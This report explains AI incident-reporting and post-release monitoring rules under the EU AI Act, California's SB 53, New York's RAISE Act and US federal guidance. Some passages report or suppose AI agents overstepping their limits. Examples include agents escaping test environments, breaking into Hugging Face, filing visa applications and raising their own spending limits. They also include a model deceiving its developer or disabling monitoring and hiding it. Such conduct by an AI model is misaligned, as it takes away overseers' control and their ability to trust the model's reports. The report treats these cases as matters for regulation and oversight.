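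A provider may also decide that a system in a listed area such as hiring is not high-risk, for example because the system only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system. The public entry would have included a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where it sells the system, but the Omnibus removed both requirements. The provider still has to write down its assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

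That deletion will save companies very little work, because they must still write the assessment. It also removes the part outsiders would most want to check, since a company that wrongly decides its product is not high-risk escapes nearly all the duties described so far.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
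| Requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Template for monitoring plans | Compulsory, due February 2, 2026 | Voluntary, due September 2, 2027 |
| Public entry for a system that its provider considers not high-risk | Includes reasons and countries | Omits both |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | To a national authority | To the AI Office, with some exceptions |

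The amendment's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The Omnibus changed the dates for the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, but the two articles are in a different chapter, whose general start date was August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats both duties as already in force for AI in many regulated products. If that is right, the Omnibus brought these duties forward by a year, although it was meant to give companies more time. Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the reporting duty.

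The later dates are more convincing because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply yet. The Omnibus also provides that a system released before the new dates comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after them. Every hiring tool now on sale was released before those dates, so its provider probably has no duty to report a serious incident today.

This exemption could last for years, because once a company has lawfully put one copy of a system on the market, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could still be exempt in 2032. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Software companies update their products often, so many will lose the exemption within months, but the rule gives them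 a reason to delay improvements or describe them as minor.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system has to pass before it goes on sale, after any "substantial modification" to the system. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

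Suppose the software firm replaces the language model inside its hiring tool. If its first assessment described such replacements and the tests that each new model must pass, the firm can go ahead. If not, and the new model reads CVs less accurately, the firm probably needs a new assessment. This resembles the change plans that the FDA approves for medical AI, but providers of hiring tools carry out the assessment themselves, so no regulator has to approve the plan. The firm puts the results in the technical file and enters a declaration that the system complies, without the test scores, in the public database.

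An employer that substantially modifies the tool becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then hand over documents, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. The European Commission has promised guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. Companies will need them because the definition gives no figure for how much a system's accuracy can fall.

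Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, the rule of thumb is that a company retraining someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the limit is 10²⁵. Writing a new system prompt involves no training, so it could never reach the limit, however much it changed the model's answers.

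### The most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks and protect the model from theft. It must also "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not require publication.

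A model released before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025).

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit models well, because it refers to the malfunction of an AI system. A model can cause damage during a developer's internal tests, before anyone has built it into a product. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the reporting duty may miss some future incidents.

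Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out the details. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and asks companies to evaluate them throughout their life. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must complete the full process of assessing and reducing risk before a release and before any significant update.

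The Code suggests several ways to monitor a model after release, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and analysis of logs that protects users' privacy. Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who test responsibly, which creates a limited safe harbour. But each company sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, and it doesn't have to give them access to a model that it can show is as safe as one already assessed.

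Each company sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think that this explanation no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or people have started to use it differently. If the company itself is about to make such a change, it must finish the update first. A serious incident or a near miss can also require an update.

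A signatory also sends an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month. A developer that replaces its best model every four months would seldom have to send these updates, although each new model needs its own report.

### How the Code handles incidents

The Code uses the same deadlines as Article 73 for similar harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for deaths, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. Unlike Article 73, the Code also has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, and gives companies five days to report them.

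Companies must look for incidents themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, this includes checking news stories, research papers and incident databases, and giving users and other businesses a clear way to report problems. After the initial report, the company updates the authorities every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If an incident took ten weeks to resolve, the final report could arrive 130 days after the incident began.

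These reports must include the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the remedy. A good public post-mortem contains much the same information, but these reports go only to the authorities. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template, which makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Filing doesn't prevent anyone from suing over the same events.

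The Code imposes only a narrow duty to publish. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, including updates, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and the duty does not cover incident reports. Because the company first judges what is necessary, a brief summary could be hard to challenge.

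### Who signed the Code

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the first list.

Article 55 binds every company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may demonstrate compliance without following the Code. Meta would therefore have to report a serious incident without undue delay, but it has not promised updates every four weeks or a public summary of its model reports. The AI Office would probably still compare Meta's methods with the Code, since it has no other detailed standard.

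The Omnibus made it less likely that the Code will bind everyone. The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, and the amendment removed that power. The Commission must instead publish its view of whether a code is adequate. Companies can rely on an adequate code to show that they comply, but following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

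### How little must become public

Authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act, so they cannot simply publish what companies send them.

| Duty | Who receives the full result | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan and data for a high-risk system | The provider's own file, open to authorities | Nothing |
| Serious incident report on a high-risk system | National authority or AI Office | Nothing |
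| Deployer's warning about a risk or incident | Provider and authority | Nothing |
| Correction or recall of a high-risk system that breaks the rules | Distributors and deployers, and the authority if there is a risk | The system's status in the database |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Authority | A summary, if the deployer is a public body |
| Registration of a high-risk system | EU database | Maker, purpose, status and instructions, with exceptions such as policing |
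| New assessment after a substantial modification | Technical file | A declaration that the system complies |
| Serious incident report on a systemic-risk model | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing |
| Model report and updates under the Code | AI Office | A summary, where necessary for systemic risk |
| Description of a general-purpose model's training data | The public | A summary |

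The last row lists the broadest publication duty for general-purpose models, which also applies to less capable ones. It covers what went into a model but not how the model behaves in use.

The public may therefore learn that a provider has recalled a high-risk system without learning why. Researchers could not even count the incident reports, which they can do with American crash data.

### A comparison with the Digital Services Act

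Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require publication. Under the Act, the Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, the company must then assess the risks its service poses to society and pay for an independent audit. It must publish the risk assessment, the audit and its response to the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, although it can remove confidential details.

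Zalando, an online clothing and shoe retailer, is one of the designated platforms and must publish an audited assessment of its risks. The developer of a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks, however, may have to publish only a summary.

By the end of 2025 the Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot. The obvious candidate was ChatGPT, whose search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, according to OpenAI. That is well over twice the threshold, and the Commission said it was examining the figures. The duties apply to a service over the threshold only after the Commission adopts a decision designating it. The Commission also has to decide whether a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine.

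The Digital Services Act already covers chatbots inside designated services to some extent. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X, a designated platform, had properly assessed the risks of adding features from Grok, its built-in chatbot. The Omnibus connects the Digital Services Act to the AI Act by putting the AI Office in charge of AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves. For these systems, the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act are the starting point.

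Outsiders would probably learn more about a chatbot from those audits than from anything published under the AI Act. The audits happen every year and cover the service as people use it, including its filters and design. They are a poor way to find a faulty update, though, because the report may appear more than a year after the fault.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. His firm, which represents AI companies in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. He thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to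 have their documents ready.

The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. These could supply evidence that a developer would rather not report. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, according to Uuk. An information request is an early step and does not mean a company has broken the law.

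If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, order the company to reduce its risks, or restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus gave the Office further powers over AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to preserve data. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million a day.

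The Office must publish its decisions in these cases, including the company's name, the main content and any penalty. This is more than the Act requires companies to disclose, but it happens only at the end of a case. For now, these powers matter mostly for banned uses of AI and the rules on labelling AI content, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

### Complaints from industry and civil society

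Companies object that they cannot tell which events they have to report. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The complaint is fair. For example, if a faulty system costs 5,000 customers €100 each, the definition does not settle whether to count one loss of €500,000 or 5,000 losses that are each too small to be serious, so two honest companies could disagree about whether to report it.

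They also worry about having to report one event several times, as Taylor Wessing notes. Suppose an intruder breaks into the hiring tool, copies thousands of CVs and changes the rankings to exclude older applicants. Data protection law generally allows 72 hours to report the stolen CVs to one authority, while the AI Act allows 15 days to report the discrimination to another. If the employer is a bank, financial rules may require a third report.

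The Act already reduces some of this overlap. If a provider of a system for one of the listed uses has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A shared form that sends each authority the relevant parts would reduce the overlap further without hiding anything from regulators. The Omnibus mostly reduced the burden through delays, simpler paperwork for smaller companies and shorter public entries.

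Civil society groups have the opposite concern. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

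The AI Office already has the legal power to test a model, so it mainly needs staff, computing power and technical access. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

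## What do American states and the federal government require or propose?

State laws, mainly California's SB 53, require developers of the most capable AI models to report a few very serious kinds of incident to state officials, who keep the individual reports confidential. No federal law requires similar reporting for AI models in general. A White House task force has demanded immediate reports, and members of Congress have made three proposals, but none of these is legally binding.

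| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on the most capable ("frontier") models | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Law, in force since January 2026; annual reports start in July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier models | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's law on frontier models | Enacted |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors | Signed; state agencies are preparing to carry them out |
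| Governor Newsom's November recommendations | Proposals |
| Ten practices from three federal agencies | Voluntary advice |
| The White House accord with AI companies | A pledge |
| The White House demand for immediate disclosure | An official demand, not a statute or regulation |
| The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress | Not law |

### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

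SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later training by the developer counts towards the total. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ calculations in initial training and another 3 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would cover it.

Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The software firm behind the refund chatbot has none of these duties because it didn't train the model.

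A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card.

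The law does not define "substantial modification." Each large developer decides for itself what counts as one and explains how it decides in its published safety framework. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that a new system prompt or a looser filter needs no new report.

The framework must also describe how the company would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring monitoring after release. The law has no equivalent of the EU's monitoring duty for high-risk systems.

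A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons for the change. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

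California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $600 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more to the largest developers than California's penalty.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

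Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

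| Kind of incident | Harm that must have happened |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm resulting from the catastrophe |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not occur in a test designed to provoke it |

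Only the last kind can cover a near miss. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, but a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report it. The difference matters because a warning is most useful before anyone has used the stolen weights.

Property damage short of a catastrophe doesn't count either. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $200 million worth of a company's data, the incident would not meet the third definition unless somebody was injured. It might meet the fourth if the agent had deceived its developer along the way. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, notes that California officials considered one of the best-known incidents of 2026 to be below the state's threshold. In that incident, OpenAI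 agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of that discovery.

### What officials and the public learn

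The law requires only four items on the state's reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the model's version, the cause or the logs. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code, by contrast, calls for signatories to provide updates every four weeks and a final report on the root cause.

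LaRoche (2026) similarly argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws in general require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. This gap is serious for software because routine deletion can destroy a log within weeks. If a company reported on the fifteenth day and Cal OES asked for the logs a month later, they might already have been deleted.

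Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they give Cal OES in writing. These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before the public can. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

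California's public-records law exempts both the incident reports and the summaries, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a request. The attorney general or Cal OES may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security.

Starting in 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may reveal very little, because only a few companies train models this large and the definition covers rare events. The total in a typical year might be zero, one or two. Readers could probably guess the company if Cal OES described a single incident in any detail, but they would learn nothing about the cause if it published only the number. A total of zero would be as ambiguous as the lack of reports about most medical AI devices.

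### From an expert report to "trust but verify"

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that the state rely on companies' technical knowledge but make sure others could check their claims, an approach it called "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

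Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that because AI changes so fast, early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the claims.

So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives Cal OES no power of its own to test a model or inspect a company's servers. Officials depend mainly on what developers send, on whistleblowers, and on outsiders who compare a company's published promises with its conduct. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Whistleblowers may be the state's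 best source, since they can see events that their employer has decided fall below the reporting threshold.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul and the Legislature agreed on amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53. The act now uses California's term and definition for a critical safety incident. The biggest differences are that New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting these incidents and creates a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

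| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
| Publication | Safety frameworks and transparency reports; anonymised annual summary of incidents | Safety frameworks; annual report from the new office |
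| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If a developer establishes at noon on March 1, 2027 that it has had a critical safety incident, it will have until noon on March 4 to tell New York and until March 16 to tell California. It will probably write one report by the earlier deadline and send it to both states. New York's rule could therefore speed up reporting to California.

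The shorter deadline suits a first warning better than a full explanation. Three days is enough time to establish that a model has injured someone, but often not enough to find out why. New York's new office may matter more than the deadline, because specialists who deal with the same companies every year are better able to notice a misleading report.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi's report treats the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's SB 53. This common model makes it easier for developers to comply, but it can also spread a gap in California's definition to other states.

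### Companion chatbots and crisis referrals

A second California law, SB 243, requires regular publication of figures from a product in use, which SB 53 does not. Newsom signed it in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. It is less clear whether the law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which some people use as a companion.

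An operator must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis line, and must publish details of it. From July 1, 2027, it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes its procedures and gives the number of such referrals it made in the previous calendar year. The reports must not identify users. The office posts the data on its website.

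This is one of the few American laws that require AI companies to disclose what happens after release, but it requires a count of referrals rather than a rate. A small operator with a high referral rate could therefore report fewer referrals than a large operator with a low one.

Even the rate would be ambiguous. A higher rate could mean that more users are in distress, or that the chatbot offers the crisis line whenever someone mentions a bad day. An operator could lower its rate by referring only the most obvious cases, which might put people in danger. The law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, which may limit differences in when chatbots make referrals. The state could make the figures much more useful by also collecting the number of users and the results of random checks.

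Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets people sue. Anyone injured by a violation can seek damages of at least $1,000 per violation. A family could therefore use an operator's published procedure as evidence that the operator failed to follow it.

### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies accountable, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the complaint and OpenAI's response.

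In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave tiers or had sections for the four categories.

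OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements.

That answer is plausible for cyberattacks, since OpenAI published a detailed assessment and gave Astra its highest rating, "critical". It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older policy includes no assessment of that risk. OpenAI might have assigned the missing tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks. The Midas Project has a reasonable case on the facts Forlini reports, but it remains an allegation. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

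The dispute also shows a weakness in the law's design. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. It is much harder to break a promise to "consider relevant risks" than a promise to rate every model in four categories, so strict enforcement might encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents would reduce that incentive.

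But the Midas Project could make its complaint only because both the framework and the system cards were public. If OpenAI had sent them confidentially to Cal OES, nobody outside the state government could have compared them.

### What California may do next

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in September 2026, after a summer in which AI models escaped from several companies' test environments. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order also set up a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's laws, including ways to shut down a dangerous model.

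It also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Together, the laws could help provide the trained outside assessors required for a "trust but verify" approach, and the register would help the public see whether an auditor also earns money from the companies it checks.

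The recommendations followed on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, instead of each company, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testing and verification would be compulsory during training, development and deployment.
- Developers would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
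- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

The first two would change monitoring after release the most. Currently, a developer can write a weak framework and follow it faithfully. Under the proposal, the developer would have to meet a standard it didn't write, and someone independent would keep checking after customers start using the model. The announcement leaves important details open, such as how often those checks would happen and whether the public could read the results.

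The recommendations have no effect on their own because new duties of this kind need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will have to decide whether to pursue them.

Ziosi and twelve co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concentrate on making California's existing law work. They argue that early decisions will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The state has to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also needs more people who can evaluate models, and it must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

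This advice is sensible, and the order matters, because widening the definition of an incident without hiring people to read the reports would produce a backlog. But the authors are not detached observers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert report, now works at Anthropic, and his co-author Michael Chen has joined Cal OES. The Carnegie report discloses both moves.

### Ten voluntary federal practices

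In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten practices in five stages. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

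| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and protect them from interference. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Contain and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
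| Report | 8. Coordinate with the people and organisations affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The last three practices treat affected parties, the government and the public as separate audiences, as many safety rules in other industries do. According to Hoefer, the document gives companies channels to share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. It also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a report after each incident, which would supply much of what LaRoche found missing from state laws.

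However, the ten practices aren't legally binding, so a developer could adopt the ones on technical controls and skip the one on publication. The public also can't tell from the advice alone which companies follow it.

The agencies' most useful contribution is probably their definition of a "control incident". This is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and it can occur during development, testing or use. A "control near miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

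"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to do it. Suppose the shoe shop has an agent that reorders stock within a monthly budget. If the agent finds a way to raise its own spending limit and orders 4,000 pairs of boots, that is a control incident. If it does the same because a supplier hid an instruction in an invoice, the agencies wouldn't treat the agent's actions as the primary cause, because an attacker directed them. The shop would lose the same amount of money either way, but the first case calls for tighter limits on the agent and the second for better protection against hidden instructions.

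The definition also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions.

Few events meet both the federal definition and California's.

| Hypothetical event | Federal control incident? | Reportable under SB 53? |
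|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and reads another company's files; nobody is hurt | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary work and hides that it did so | Yes | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No, it is a cybersecurity incident | No |
| An agent escapes its developer's control and injures someone | Yes | Yes |
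| The refund chatbot gives wrong advice because of a new instruction | No | No |

Companies would therefore file many more reports if they had to use the federal definition. It would still exclude everyday failures like the refund advice, in which the system roughly follows its instructions.

The agencies describe control incidents in slightly different ways. A press release from NSA (2026) refers to significant actions "with real-world impacts", while the joint document includes events that affect no outside party. A company that relied on the press release might leave out an agent that disabled a monitor inside its own laboratory, even though the government would want that warning. The practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

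*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the agencies' recommendations as the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for AI test environments. The agencies warn companies against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies did almost exactly that, because there was too much data for people to read.

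The agencies also recommend working with independent outside auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and want the two companies to use established cybersecurity firms as well. Those firms have more experience investigating break-ins but may have less experience judging why a model did something nobody told it to do, so a serious investigation might need both kinds of auditor.

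SB 53 could give voluntary federal guidance legal force. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's and it is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state's, which would let it report once, to the federal government. If it then failed to follow that standard, it would violate California law.

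More federal guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

### The White House task force

President Trump issued an executive order on super intelligence on September 29, 2026, and announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court can enforce it.

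The administration's tone hardened in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

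The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

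Companies have strong reasons to cooperate anyway, because they sell to the government and do not want to provoke a president who could make their business harder. But such a demand gives them less guidance than a statute with a definition and a deadline. It also gives the public no right to see the reports, and a later administration could quickly drop it.

By November the task force may have decided that threats were discouraging candour. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily reported critical incidents. This account is weak evidence, because it comes from a software vendor's blog and gives conflicting dates for the meeting. If the account is right, the policy would resemble the protection American pilots get when they report their own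 mistakes. It would be weaker in one respect, because advice to federal agencies does not stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

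Six large companies could sign contracts by then, but it matters more whether an auditor can examine a system in use, return without an invitation and publish criticism. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that companies will grant extensive access if they can remove confidential material from the published findings. An accord that sets only a date for hiring auditors lets the companies paying them decide those terms.

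### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for federal law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting duties would remain in force.

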